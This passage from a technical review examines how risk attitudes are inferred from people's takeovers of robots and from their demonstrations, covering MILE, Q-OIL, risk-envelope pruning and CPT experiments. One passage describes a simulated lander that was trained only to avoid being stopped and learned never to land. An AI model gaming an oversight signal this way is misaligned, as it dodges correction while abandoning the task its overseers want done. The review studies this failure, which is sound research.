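With the ordinary average as ρ, this is MILE's rule again, written in losses. With CVaR at α = 0.2, the robot's course counts as 10, and the probability of a takeover is

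Φ((10 − 0 − 3) / 5) = Φ(1.4) ≈ 0.92.

The second ρ matters when the supervisor might also drop the glass. If she drops it with probability 0.005, her average loss is 0.5, but at α = 0.2 she counts it as 2.5, and the probability of a takeover falls from 0.92 to 0.82. For a risk-neutral supervisor, it falls from 0.42 to 0.38. If the supervisor is as likely as the robot to drop the glass, the two risk terms cancel and the probability of a takeover is 0.27 for any ρ. A cautious supervisor therefore takes over more often than a risk-neutral one only if she thinks her own course is safer than the robot's.

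The same method works for the other models of risk attitude if the modeller first converts the robot's course into an equivalent certain loss, so that the noise has the same units in every model. The takeover probabilities for the glass and the plastic tubs are as follows.

| Model of risk attitude | 2% chance of losing 100 | 50% chance of losing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Expected utility, k = 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
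| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| CPT | 0.60 | 0.49 |

With this much noise, all but the CVaR supervisor are hard to tell apart. A modeller would need about thirty carries to distinguish 0.60 from 0.42 with any confidence, and about eighty to distinguish 0.53 from 0.42. For the tubs, the average and CPT differ by only five percentage points, even though they favour different choices.

MILE can reproduce the cautious supervisor's 0.92 only if some other part of the model accounts for her caution. Adding noise does not work, just as it did not under Boltzmann choice. Setting c to −5 works for the glass, but it implies that taking over is itself worth 5 to her. It also makes MILE predict a takeover 84 per cent of the time with a robot that never drops anything, whereas the cautious supervisor would take over 27 per cent of the time, purely because of noise. If the modeller fixes c at 3 instead,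 the mental model, which MILE learns from the same data, can account for the caution. MILE would then infer that she expects the robot to drop one glass in ten.

The closest published model concerns how drivers decide whether to accept an automated car's advice. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people in China to rate their gains and losses from −10 to 10 in several situations. In one, the car advises whether to give way at an intersection where another vehicle may be in the driver's blind spot. On average, people rated avoiding a vehicle that was there at 5.57 and failing to avoid it at −3.96. When the road was clear, they rated giving way at 0.25 and driving on at 2.77.

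The model weights these ratings by how often the car is right. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and advises driving on, the comparison is

- drive on: 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) ≈ 2.1
- avoid: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 ≈ 0.8

so the driver should follow the advice. CVaR at α = 0.2 reverses the choice. In the worst fifth of cases, driving on is worth about −0.6 on average and avoiding is worth 0.25.

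In a driving simulator, 54 people with no time limit came within about 15 per cent of the best score possible under the averaging model. This is only weak evidence that they were risk-neutral. The experiment used cars that were right 60, 90 or 99 per cent of the time, and at this intersection averaging and CVaR at α = 0.2 lead to different choices only when the 90 per cent car advises driving on.

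### What supervisors did in experiments

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE's predictions on ten people aged 20 to 28. A robot arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. Each participant first watched three attempts to learn roughly what the robot could do, and could then take over whenever they liked. The takeover rate was about 30 to 40 per cent. MILE predicted takeovers better than a baseline that always predicted no takeover, and better than a neural network trained on the data from earlier rounds.

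The comparison supports the idea that people weigh their own action against what they expect from the robot. But neither competing model included a risk measure, so the comparison is not evidence for averaging in particular. The same formula with CVaR might have predicted these takeovers equally well.

*Q-OIL*, which appeared in November 2026, challenges a different assumption, that people react to what the robot is doing at that moment. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used its values to score the robot's actions.

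The ratio between the value of the robot's action and that of the best available action was nearly the same whether or not people took over. If supervisors decided as MILE and RLIF assume, the robot's action should have been worse, relative to the best available, when they took over. Recent progress, meaning the change in the value of the robot's situation over the last k steps, better distinguished moments with a takeover from those without. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or fall in that value, so the researchers built a rule that assigns a takeover one probability if progress is below a threshold and another if it is not.

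They then compared three rules on held-out data:

| Rule | Share of takeovers it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| Poor current action | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress rule was clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers did not happen. The figures may also slightly overstate its performance, because *Q-OIL* describes both the test data and the data used to choose k and the threshold as held out, so the two may overlap.

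What people did after taking over also fits poorly with MILE and RLIF. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, and 30 per cent of the stretches under human control moved the task backwards. If people took over because they had a clearly better action ready, the first figure should be higher and the second lower. Still, the values came from a trained policy, not from the participants, who may have believed their actions were better.

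Two features of the study limit what it can show about risk. First, according to *Q-OIL*, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they learned this criterion from the instructions, that partly explains why progress mattered. Second, the tasks rewarded only success, with a discount for delay, so a situation's value mostly reflected how soon the robot would finish. Nothing expensive could break, and there were no rare accidents that a fearful supervisor might take over to prevent.

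In the kitchen, by contrast, a robot that carries a glass briskly across the room makes steady progress until it drops the glass, so a rule based only on time to completion would never predict this supervisor's takeover. The rule could respond to danger if the values included possible damage, but the modeller would again have to choose between an average and a risk measure. If the drop probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in a few seconds, the average loss rises by 1, while CVaR at α = 0.2 rises by 5. With a threshold of 3, only the cautious supervisor, whose risk is measured by CVaR, would react.

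### Delay, attention and memory

The results on progress suggest that supervisors respond to a stretch of behaviour rather than a single instant. This makes it harder to infer risk attitude from the timing of takeovers, because a slow response can look like tolerance of risk.

Suppose the robot is moving towards the edge of a table, and the chance that it will drop the glass rises from zero by 0.005 per second. Without choice noise, a supervisor with α = 0.2 decides to act when the chance reaches 0.006, because 0.006 × 100 / 0.2 = 3. That happens after 1.2 seconds. If she needs another 2.8 seconds to take control, the takeover comes at 4 seconds, when the chance is 0.02. A learner that ignores the delay would infer that α is two thirds, which would make her seem much less cautious than she is. Such a delay is realistic, at least on the road. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which drivers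 took 2.5 to 3 seconds on average to take over.

Inattention has a similar effect on how often people take over. The cautious supervisor takes the glass on 92 per cent of the carries she watches. If she watches only 46 per cent of them, she takes over on 42 per cent of all carries, the same rate as a risk-neutral supervisor who always watches.

Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that a supervisor may also deliberately let the robot fail in a recoverable way before taking control, and they list MILE's reliance on the current state as a limitation. A supervisor who knows she can still catch the glass a second later may leave the robot alone without accepting more risk that it breaks.

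Memory is harder to allow for, because the modeller has to specify what accumulates. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, model a driver whose distrust of an automated car builds up over time. Every tenth of a second, her evidence against the car grows by

drift rate × current difference in driving style + random noise,

and she takes over when the total reaches a threshold. The difference in style combines three things: how far the car's distance from the vehicle ahead departs from the distance she would keep, the same comparison for speed, and how late she expects to arrive.

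Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people for short drives in a simulator, behind a vehicle that slowed down near roadworks, and fitted the model to 29 takeovers. The fitted drift rates and thresholds were positively correlated because a driver who needs more evidence but gathers it faster can take over at the same time as one who needs less. For example, if one driver's evidence grows by 0.2 per step and her threshold is 20, she takes over after 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If a second driver's evidence grows by 0.4 per step and her threshold is 40, she also takes over after 10 seconds. With the same random noise, the second driver's takeover times would vary half as much, but a modeller would need many takeovers by each driver to see this. Zhong and colleagues modelled only the first takeover in each drive.

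The evidence in this model is about unfamiliar driving and lateness rather than possible harm, so even a well-measured threshold would not be a risk attitude. Of the 34 takeovers in the simulator, 19 happened when the car drove conservatively and 15 when it drove aggressively. Participants lost part of a cash bonus if they arrived late, so some may have taken over from the conservative car to save time. A learner that treated every takeover as a sign of caution would wrongly infer that those drivers wanted more cautious driving, when they wanted to go faster.

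Time pressure can also change the choice itself. Zhang and colleagues gave another 54 people between half a second and two and a half seconds to accept or reject the car's advice. With half a second, they fell 49 per cent short of the best possible score, compared with 24 per cent at two and a half seconds. The shortest limit made people more conservative when overtaking or choosing a route, and more likely to follow the car's advice at the intersection. A model with a fixed α would have to treat the more conservative choices as greater risk aversion, although only the time available had changed.

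### Predicting takeovers without a motive

A robot can also learn to predict takeovers without modelling why they happen. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robotic hand and an operator who takes control by pressing a foot pedal. After each step, the learner records whether the pedal was down. A neural network then learns to predict, from the current situation and the planned action, the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. The robot avoids actions that make this probability high.

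The method reduced the need for help. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3 per cent for a version without the predictive network. Part of this reduction came from the network's other predictions, such as whether the robot was about to succeed. But learning was slower in both tasks in which the researchers removed only the takeover warning and kept the other predictions.

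Yin and colleagues leave the predicted probability out of the robot's reward. They argue that it depends on the operator's habits and attention as well as the real danger of failure, so it does not measure how bad an outcome is. They also warn that the network learns the operator's takeover threshold and may need adjusting for someone more or less cautious. Their experiment cannot show how well such a network captures personal caution, because it used a single operator who followed a fixed rule of taking over if the hand was about to leave its workspace, or if it was losing or had dropped the object.

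For the supervisor in the kitchen, a network of this kind would learn that she takes the glass 92 per cent of the time. That prediction would be right whether she is cautious, values the glass highly, enjoys carrying things or distrusts the robot. It would also be right if she reacts slowly, as long as she always reacts in the same way. But if she moves to the next room, a takeover requires more effort. MILE can represent that with a higher c, while a network with no training data from the next room has no basis for predicting how her behaviour would change. The network may also need more data than MILE, since the neural network in Korkmaz and Bıyık's study, which also assumed no motive, predicted takeovers less well than MILE after a few rounds.

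Robots can also treat each takeover as a punishment. In the learning method of Luo and colleagues, the robot receives a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and zero for every other step, and it learns to avoid the −1. It will copy the supervisor's caution if she takes over because she is cautious. But it will also slow down, wrongly, for a supervisor who takes the glass only because takeovers require little effort from her.

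This method depends heavily on when supervisors take over. On a simulated pen-turning task, the robot averaged a score of 78 when simulated supervisors took over because of a gap in value, and 35 when they took over at random. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that learning to avoid takeovers can fail even when the takeovers are sensible. It represents the supervisor by a function that gives the probability of a takeover for each situation and action, without assuming anything about her reasons. Usually, many policies avoid takeovers equally well, and some are useless. In one simulation, the supervisor stops a lunar lander only when it descends too fast near the ground. A robot trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

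In the kitchen, a supervisor who tolerates a lot of risk steps in only when an accident is close, so her record doesn't determine most of what the robot should do. The robot could avoid all her takeovers by never picking up a glass. Pronovost and colleagues deal with this by penalising the robot for straying far from the policy it had before the takeovers began. A robot that already knew roughly how to carry glasses would keep carrying them and change mainly the behaviour that made her step in. The penalty would help much less if the robot started with a poor policy.

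## How is a risk attitude inferred from demonstrations?

Researchers have not yet fitted a risk measure to takeovers, but they have inferred one from demonstrations. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed a method that assumes only that the risk measure is coherent. Neuroscientists had already studied people's risk aversion in an investment game, but they fixed the form of the risk measure beforehand.

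A coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope, so finding the envelope is enough to determine the measure. Singh and colleagues later extended the method, proved a convergence theorem and tested it in a more realistic driving simulator.

### Cutting down the risk envelope

In the simplest version, the learner is given a measure of how bad each outcome is for the person. It starts with every probability distribution over the outcomes and uses each observed action to rule out some of these distributions.

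Suppose the supervisor carries a tray along a corridor, past a door that someone may open in front of her. She would like to walk at 4 km/h. If the door stays shut, walking at u km/h costs her (4 − u)² in lost time. If it opens, she has to stop suddenly, and the spill costs u². When the door opens with probability q, her average cost is

(1 − q)(4 − u)² + qu²,

which is lowest at u = 4(1 − q). The true probability is 0.1, so a risk-neutral supervisor would walk at 3.6 km/h. This one walks at 3. The learner then takes three steps:

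1. It finds the distributions under which 3 km/h would be the best speed, meaning that no small change of speed would lower the average cost. Only q = 0.25 qualifies.
2. It works out the average cost of the observed speed under those distributions and takes the highest value. Here there is one value, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.
3. It discards every distribution under which the observed speed would cost more than 3 on average. That removes every q above 0.25.

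The cut never removes part of the person's true envelope. A cautious person rates each speed by its worst average cost over her envelope and picks the speed with the lowest rating. At that speed, some mixture of the worst distributions in her envelope must meet the condition in step 1, so the number in step 2 is at least as high as the risk she assigned to her own action. No distribution in her envelope can give a higher cost than that risk, so none can give a cost above the number in step 2.

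Each cut shortens an interval when there are two outcomes. When there are three, the possible distributions form a triangle and each cut is a straight line across it. Everything on one side of a cut is a half-space, and Singh and colleagues call the procedure sequential half-space pruning. A computer can find each cut quickly because steps 1 and 2 together form a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

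The remaining set is an outer bound, so it contains the whole envelope but may be too large. In the corridor, the learner keeps every q from 0 to 0.25, although the supervisor may never have considered a probability of zero. The extra values do no harm while an open door is the worse outcome, because then only the upper limit affects her speed. To raise the lower limit, the learner would have to see her make a choice in which a shut door was worse, for example because she needed someone to let her through.

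The convergence theorem is therefore about actions. Let P be the person's true envelope and P∞ the set that remains after infinitely many cuts. For every situation x in the region of interest, Singh and colleagues prove that

best action at x under P∞ = best action at x under P.

The theorem does not establish that P∞ and P are the same set. It requires optimal demonstrations from situations spread densely enough to leave no gaps in the region. It also requires the cost to be strictly convex in the action, so that for each outcome a plot of cost against action is a bowl with no flat stretches. Two more technical conditions concern how the cost varies with the situation and how it behaves for extreme actions. The corridor meets the convexity condition. Steering round a post does not, because the cost is low for passing on either side but very high for the course between. For non-convex costs,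 the cuts still never remove part of the true envelope, but Singh and colleagues left open when the predictions become exact.

The learner can converge quickly. In a simulated problem with three outcomes, about 20 observations were enough to recover the envelope closely, and the errors in predicted actions had fallen sharply after 10. But the simulation left out the mistakes that real people make. If the supervisor is distracted one day and walks at 3.4 km/h, the learner discards every q above 0.15 and never restores those values, even if every later walk is at 3 km/h.

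A real change of attitude causes the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues warn that if a person starts out risk-averse and becomes risk-neutral halfway through the demonstrations, the method will still describe them as risk-averse. The inferred attitude depends on which distributions the learner has already ruled out. In the corridor the error would go the other way, because one risk-neutral walk at 3.6 km/h rules out every q above 0.1.

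If the learner doesn't know the costs either, each cut involves products of cost weights and probabilities, and separating the two is a harder problem.

### Several decisions in a row

A driver makes one decision after another and cannot plan each in isolation. Majumdar and colleagues divide driving behind another car into two phases, preparing and reacting. The driver first moves to a position from which they can cope with whatever the car ahead does next, then responds when it does something new.

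The learner observes only one of the driver's possible responses. If the leader accelerates, the demonstration doesn't show what the driver would have done if the leader had braked. Majumdar and colleagues address this by assuming that the driver looks ahead to only one new manoeuvre. Nothing is uncertain during the driver's reaction, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can recover the cost weights from it. The learner then uses those weights to calculate the responses it did not observe, and makes its cut as before.

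Singh and colleagues wanted to model a driver who looks two manoeuvres ahead. Each unseen response then contains further unseen plans, which makes the equations too hard to solve. They therefore replaced the cuts with a maximum-likelihood method to look for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed behaviour most probable.

To keep the calculation manageable, they describe the envelope by a lowest and a highest probability for each thing the leader might do. They also limit the driver's options to 15 typical patterns of control input for the next 1.5 seconds and 5 for the 1.5 seconds after that, found by grouping that driver's own recorded inputs. The model applies the risk measure to the later stage first and then to the earlier one, an approach Gagne and Dayan call nested. The driver then picks a pattern by Boltzmann choice, with the risk of each pattern in place of its average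 cost and β as the reliability coefficient.

The likelihood method tolerates mistakes. Suppose the supervisor walks past the door at 3 km/h on eight occasions and at 3.6 km/h on two. Pruning would discard every q above 0.1 and treat her as risk-neutral, while the likelihood method would weigh the eight slow walks against the two fast ones. If these are the only two speeds available and β is 4, the upper limit that fits best is about 0.25. If β is 1, it is about 0.46, because a person who chooses less reliably must have a stronger reason to pick the slow speed so often. Singh and colleagues fit the envelope and the cost weights but not β, so their estimates of caution depend partly on how much noise they assumed.

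The likelihood method also lacks both guarantees. The fitted envelope may leave out part of the true one, and there is no proof that its predictions converge.

### The driving game

Singh and colleagues tested the likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow a car as closely as they could while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car carried on as before, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities.

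After a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to provide training data. A final drive provided 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds each. The cost was a weighted sum of six features that the researchers picked by hand:

- being less than 2.5 metres behind the leader, which is roughly where the cars collide
- being further back than that
- driving at a different speed from the leader
- changing acceleration abruptly
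- being out of line with the leader sideways
- crossing the edge of the road.

The comparison model used the same features, the same kind of choice noise and the same two-stage planning, but it was risk-neutral and averaged over the true probabilities. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model's errors were smaller. A negative number means the risk-neutral model did better.

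| Driver | Following distance | Relative speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |

Predictions of following distance improved for every driver, by 2.6 to 22.0 per cent. They improved most for drivers 2, 5, 6 and 9, whom Singh and colleagues describe as more averse to risk or ambiguity. That description comes largely from the fitted envelopes, so the link between aversion and larger gains is partly circular.

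Driver 2's caution, though, is visible without any model. This driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, while driver 4, whose envelope suggested risk neutrality, stayed about three lengths behind. The risk-sensitive model predicted best in the most critical situations. When driver 2 braked less than four lengths from the leader, for example, the model had assigned braking a probability of about 0.89, whereas the risk-neutral model's predictions were widely spread and included courses that closed the gap further.

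In driver 2's fitted envelope, the probability that the leader would brake ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, but the true probability was 0.3. Caution alone would not produce that range, because the envelope of someone who knew the odds and used CVaR would include 0.3 as well as higher values. The range suggests that driver 2 also overestimated how often the leader braked, or that the fit was poor. There is some evidence for a poor fit, since the risk-neutral model was clearly better in four segments, all with the cars far apart. In two of these, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about 1.5 seconds before driver 2 braked. Singh and colleagues attribute the errors to slight overfitting and say that more training data would help.

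Driver 5 is harder to interpret. The fitted envelope assigned a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues interpret this as aversion to ambiguity, which they say led driver 5 to brake early to keep a safe distance. But slowing down protects a driver if the leader brakes, and makes things worse if the leader speeds up. The model predicted driver 5 well, with errors 13 to 14 per cent smaller than the risk-neutral model's, but it does not convincingly explain why this driver braked.

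Another doubt is that the risk-sensitive model may owe some of its advantage to its extra parameters, which can correct for wrong beliefs about the leader or missing cost features as well as for risk attitude. The predictions of sideways position suggest this. Singh and colleagues expected little difference between the two models there, because the danger in the game came mainly from the leader's braking and accelerating, and they call the models comparable. Both models' errors were small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, but the risk-sensitive model's were 11.0 per cent lower on average, a slightly larger improvement than the 10.6 per cent for following distance. Even for driver 4, who was risk-neutral, the predictions improved by 12.0 per cent.

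Could the risk-neutral model have caught up by choosing different cost weights? Singh and colleagues compare the fitted weights for the four features that dominate following behaviour:

| Feature | Driver 2, risk-sensitive | Driver 2, risk-neutral | Driver 5, risk-sensitive | Driver 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Too far back | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
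| Different speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For driver 5, the risk-neutral model made up for the missing caution by exaggerating how much this driver minded being close, as expected from the glass example. For driver 2, the weights barely changed, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted far better. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot replace a risk measure.

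The conclusion holds for these six features. None of them can represent a driver who simply likes a gap of six car lengths, because the cost of distance is lowest at 2.5 metres for everyone. The risk-neutral model was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that participants knew probabilities nobody had told them. A risk-neutral model with freely fitted beliefs would have been a fairer comparison, but Singh and colleagues did not test one.

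Majumdar and colleagues' earlier joystick version of the game provides better evidence of caution in one respect. A bar on the screen counted down to the leader's next move, and one participant dropped well back just before each move and closed up again afterwards. That timing would be explained by a wish to be ready for the worst, but not by a liking for long gaps.

In that version, which used pruning, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better for eight of the ten people, by up to about 30 per cent. For one participant it did much worse, with an average error of 11.6 against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. The cuts had removed almost nothing, so the learner treated this person as someone who guarded against nearly every possible distribution. Because pruning produces an outer bound, it always makes people look extremely cautious when the data contain little information about them.

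### Fitting a formula chosen in advance

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach at about the same time. They treat the person as a Q-learning agent, which learns the value Q of each action by trial and error. After each step the agent computes a surprise,

y = reward + γ × value of the best next action − Q,

where γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. An ordinary agent then moves Q by a small multiple of y. A risk-sensitive agent moves it by the same multiple of v(y), where v is a curve that may treat good and bad surprises differently, like the value function in prospect theory.

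Suppose the supervisor has learned about the robot in this way and bad surprises count double. Her value for letting it carry the glass settles where good and bad surprises balance. If that value is a loss of x, a safe arrival is a good surprise of x and a drop is a bad surprise of 100 − x, so

0.98 × x = 2 × 0.02 × (100 − x),

which gives a loss of about 3.9. That is more than the 3 she pays for a takeover, so she takes over. If surprises counted equally, the loss would settle at 2.

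To infer v from behaviour, Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the learner knows the reward. The modeller chooses a family of curves, such as the prospect-theory family or the exponential one, and the learner adjusts the parameters step by step to make the observed choices more probable. Their main theoretical result is a way to compute the direction of each adjustment. The standard prospect-theory curve can be infinitely steep at the reference point, so they also use a slightly smoothed version. The risk attitude is only partly inferred from the data, because the modeller's choice of family limits which attitudes are possible.

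Singh and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a suitable formula in advance for a new task. Ratliff and Mazumdar value having a few parameters that are easy to interpret as loss aversion or risk sensitivity. An envelope with many faces does not offer such parameters.

The method was tested only on simulated agents. In a grid world, a standard test in which an agent moves between squares, each move went in the intended direction 93 per cent of the time. From 1,000 journeys per agent, the learner reproduced every agent's most likely path. When the agent used a prospect-theory curve and the learner assumed an exponential one, the average gap between the true and the learned choice probabilities rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the learner still got the most likely path right. A learner can therefore predict well with the wrong account of someone's risk attitude.

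In the other test, simulated passengers decided whether to accept a ride or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, D.C. The learned policies were again close to the true ones. Ratliff and Mazumdar also set the reliability coefficient and the discount factor to fixed values, although a learner studying real people would know neither value.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) goes further in fixing the risk measure. Because the same action in the same situation may be rewarding on one occasion and disappointing on the next, its method learns a distribution of rewards for each action instead of one number.

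The method alternates between two steps. First, it adjusts the reward distributions so that, for every threshold, the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner's current policy to get a total reward above it. Then it improves the policy under the new rewards, using a risk measure that the modeller has chosen. In the main experiments, this is CVaR at α = 0.05.

In one test, a simulated agent could go to a goal with a dependable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the dependable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method inferred from these demonstrations that both goals were valuable and that one of them was unpredictable. A comparison method that matched only average rewards did not detect the unpredictability.

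The result depends on choosing the right α. Suppose the supervisor uses α = 0.2 and values the glass at 100, so the robot's course counts as 10. A learner that assumes α = 0.05 multiplies the drop probability by 20 instead of 5, and would infer from the same 10 that the glass is worth only 25. It would then be careless with the glass when outcomes were certain.

Wu and colleagues tested several risk measures on a simulated running robot that sometimes suffered a heavy penalty at high speed. The demonstrator was strongly risk-averse and scored about 3,540. The learner matched that score with α = 0.05 and reached 3,384 with α = 0.5 and 2,851 with α = 0.9. With a strongly risk-seeking measure, it scored only 445. A modeller can therefore choose a somewhat wrong α without losing much performance. But because α = 0.05 and α = 0.5 perform so similarly, it would also be hard to infer from behaviour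 in this task which of them a demonstrator has. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

### Copying caution without measuring it

Much of the work after 2017 aims to imitate cautious people rather than to describe their risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, review methods from 2018 and 2019 that make a learner match both the average of the demonstrator's total reward and its CVaR at a chosen level. They argue that these two numbers describe too little of the distribution. Two supervisors might have the same average loss, both overall and in the worst 20 per cent of cases, yet differ greatly in how often they suffer a disaster.

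Lazzati and Metelli also point out that these methods produce memoryless policies, which choose actions based only on the current situation. But someone carrying the last tray of the evening may slow down if nothing has broken yet, to protect a perfect record. They prove that in some tasks with only three steps, no memoryless policy comes close to matching the demonstrator's distribution of total reward.

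Their own method matches the entire distribution. It lets the learner's actions depend on the total reward so far, rounded to limit the number of cases. In the simplest version, the learner counts how often the demonstrator took each action for each combination of situation and running total, and copies those frequencies. The main results assume the learner knows the reward.

The output is a policy and contains no risk measure. A robot trained this way could break glasses as rarely as the supervisor does, but it would have no basis for deciding how carefully to carry soup over a white carpet. For that, it would need an estimate of the supervisor's risk attitude. Some researchers still try to estimate this attitude. Liu, Liu and Wei infer distortion measures, and others choose questions to ask the person.

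### From drivers to supervisors

The only people in these experiments were the ten drivers in each game, who controlled their own cars rather than watching a machine and deciding whether to step in. The other demonstrators were simulated agents and, in one experiment by Wu and colleagues, mice exploring an arena. These experiments therefore don't show how much risk a person accepts from a robot.

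The pruning method would also need changes before it could use takeovers. It depends on small adjustments, such as walking slightly faster or braking slightly less, but a supervisor can only take over or not. Suppose she knows that a drop incurs a loss of 100 and a takeover a loss of 3. If she lets the robot continue, every drop probability in her envelope must be 0.03 or less, so the learner can discard all higher probabilities. If she takes over, at least one must be 0.03 or more, which is informative but does not let the learner discard any single probability.

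Pruning would therefore learn only from the moments when she left the robot alone, and she may not have been watching then. If she once looked at her phone while the robot carried a glass with a drop probability of 0.02, the learner would permanently rule out every α below two thirds. The likelihood method could also use takeovers, and it would still work if she occasionally stopped watching, though not if she did so habitually.

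## Do people working with machines choose as prospect theory predicts?

People who work with machines often pass up the option with the better average outcome. Prospect theory can usually explain these choices, but so can simpler kinds of caution, mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences, and few experiments have tried to tell these explanations apart. Kwon and colleagues made the main comparison, between cumulative prospect theory (CPT) and a Boltzmann model, in which people are risk-neutral apart from noise in their choices.

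### The yellow light

In the first study, 30 people in the United States imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The light turned red either 5 or 95 per cent of the time. Some questions stated this chance, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and others left people to guess. Half the questions had an eight-second time limit.

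Most people stopped in every version. On average, stopping is the better choice at 95 per cent but the worse one at 5 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues measured how far each model's predicted split between stopping and accelerating was from the actual split. They used the logarithm of the KL divergence, so a more negative score means a closer match. CPT scored −5.7 and the risk-neutral model −3.3. CPT's whole advantage came from the 5 per cent case, since the two models did about equally well at 95 per cent.

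This result was almost inevitable, because CPT can favour the option with the worse average and Boltzmann choice cannot. CPT also has six adjustable parameters, while the Boltzmann model has one. Each version of the question supplies only one number to fit, the share of people who stopped, so the scores add little to the fact that most people stopped. The significance tests also add little, because they appear to count 30 samples of the model's parameters instead of people. In the second study, 50 people answered online, but the test has the degrees of freedom of 30 data points.

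With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, CPT treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $500 as equivalent to a certain loss of about $41, although the average loss is $25. CPT therefore predicts stopping if the late fine is below about $41, whereas comparing average losses predicts stopping only if the fine is below $25. If the fine is between those amounts, only CPT predicts the observed stopping.

But a driver may also stop because she fears a crash as well as a ticket, and someone who gives even a little weight to a crash could stop without being risk-averse. In further questions, where one option was far better on average, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention to the numbers and not stopping out of habit. They may still have worried about a crash, because a big enough late fine would outweigh that worry.

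CPT's more distinctive prediction is that people will gamble on a likely loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one, but the study hardly tests this. Under the standard parameters, a 95 per cent chance of losing $500 feels as bad as a certain loss of about $416, so CPT predicts a gamble only if the late fine is more than $416.

### Two towers

In the second study, people chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot arm. The stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. Of the 50 people who answered online, a large majority chose the stable tower. CPT again fitted far better, with a score of −8.7 against −1.3.

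The two towers' average scores differ by one point. The online participants learned the odds from five videos of each tower, and one of the five unstable towers stayed up. Anyone who put the chance of success at 19 per cent instead of 20 would expect 19.95 points from the unstable tower and should choose the stable one on averages alone. Some people may also have wanted to see a tower stand, regardless of the points it earned.

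CPT with its standard parameters does not explain this choice. It gives a 20 per cent chance of a gain a weight of about 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth about 23 certain points, so it predicts that people will gamble. CPT fits the data only because Kwon and colleagues let its parameters vary. Ordinary expected utility, which combines the same curved value function with the true probability, makes the gamble worth about 17 points and correctly predicts that people will choose the stable tower.

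Ten members of the Stanford community then built real towers with the arm. After ten practice rounds, they did one round with a robot that used CPT and one with a robot that used the risk-neutral model. They built the stable tower 75 per cent of the time. The risk-neutral robot predicted the other tower and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the CPT robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Any robot that predicted the stable tower would have brought the same benefit, including one that only counted which towers people had built in practice.

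### A fairer test in a maze

An appendix to the same paper contains better evidence. Seventeen people each played two maze games with a two-minute limit. Players could see the rewards in two versions of a maze and knew that they were in the first with probability 0.95 and in the second with probability 0.05. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and tested them on that person's route through the other. CPT predicted better, even though its extra parameters are less of an advantage in such a test, because a model that overfits the route through one maze will do badly on the other.

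In one choice, 12 of the 17 chose a 5 per cent chance of a reward of 25 over a certain reward of 2. In another, 15 of the 17 settled for about 0.9 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, although the riskier route was worth slightly more on average. CPT with the standard parameters predicts both. The table compares its predictions with those of CVaR at α = 0.2 for all the choices described so far in which most people chose the option worth less on average. The first row assumes a late fine between $25 and $41.

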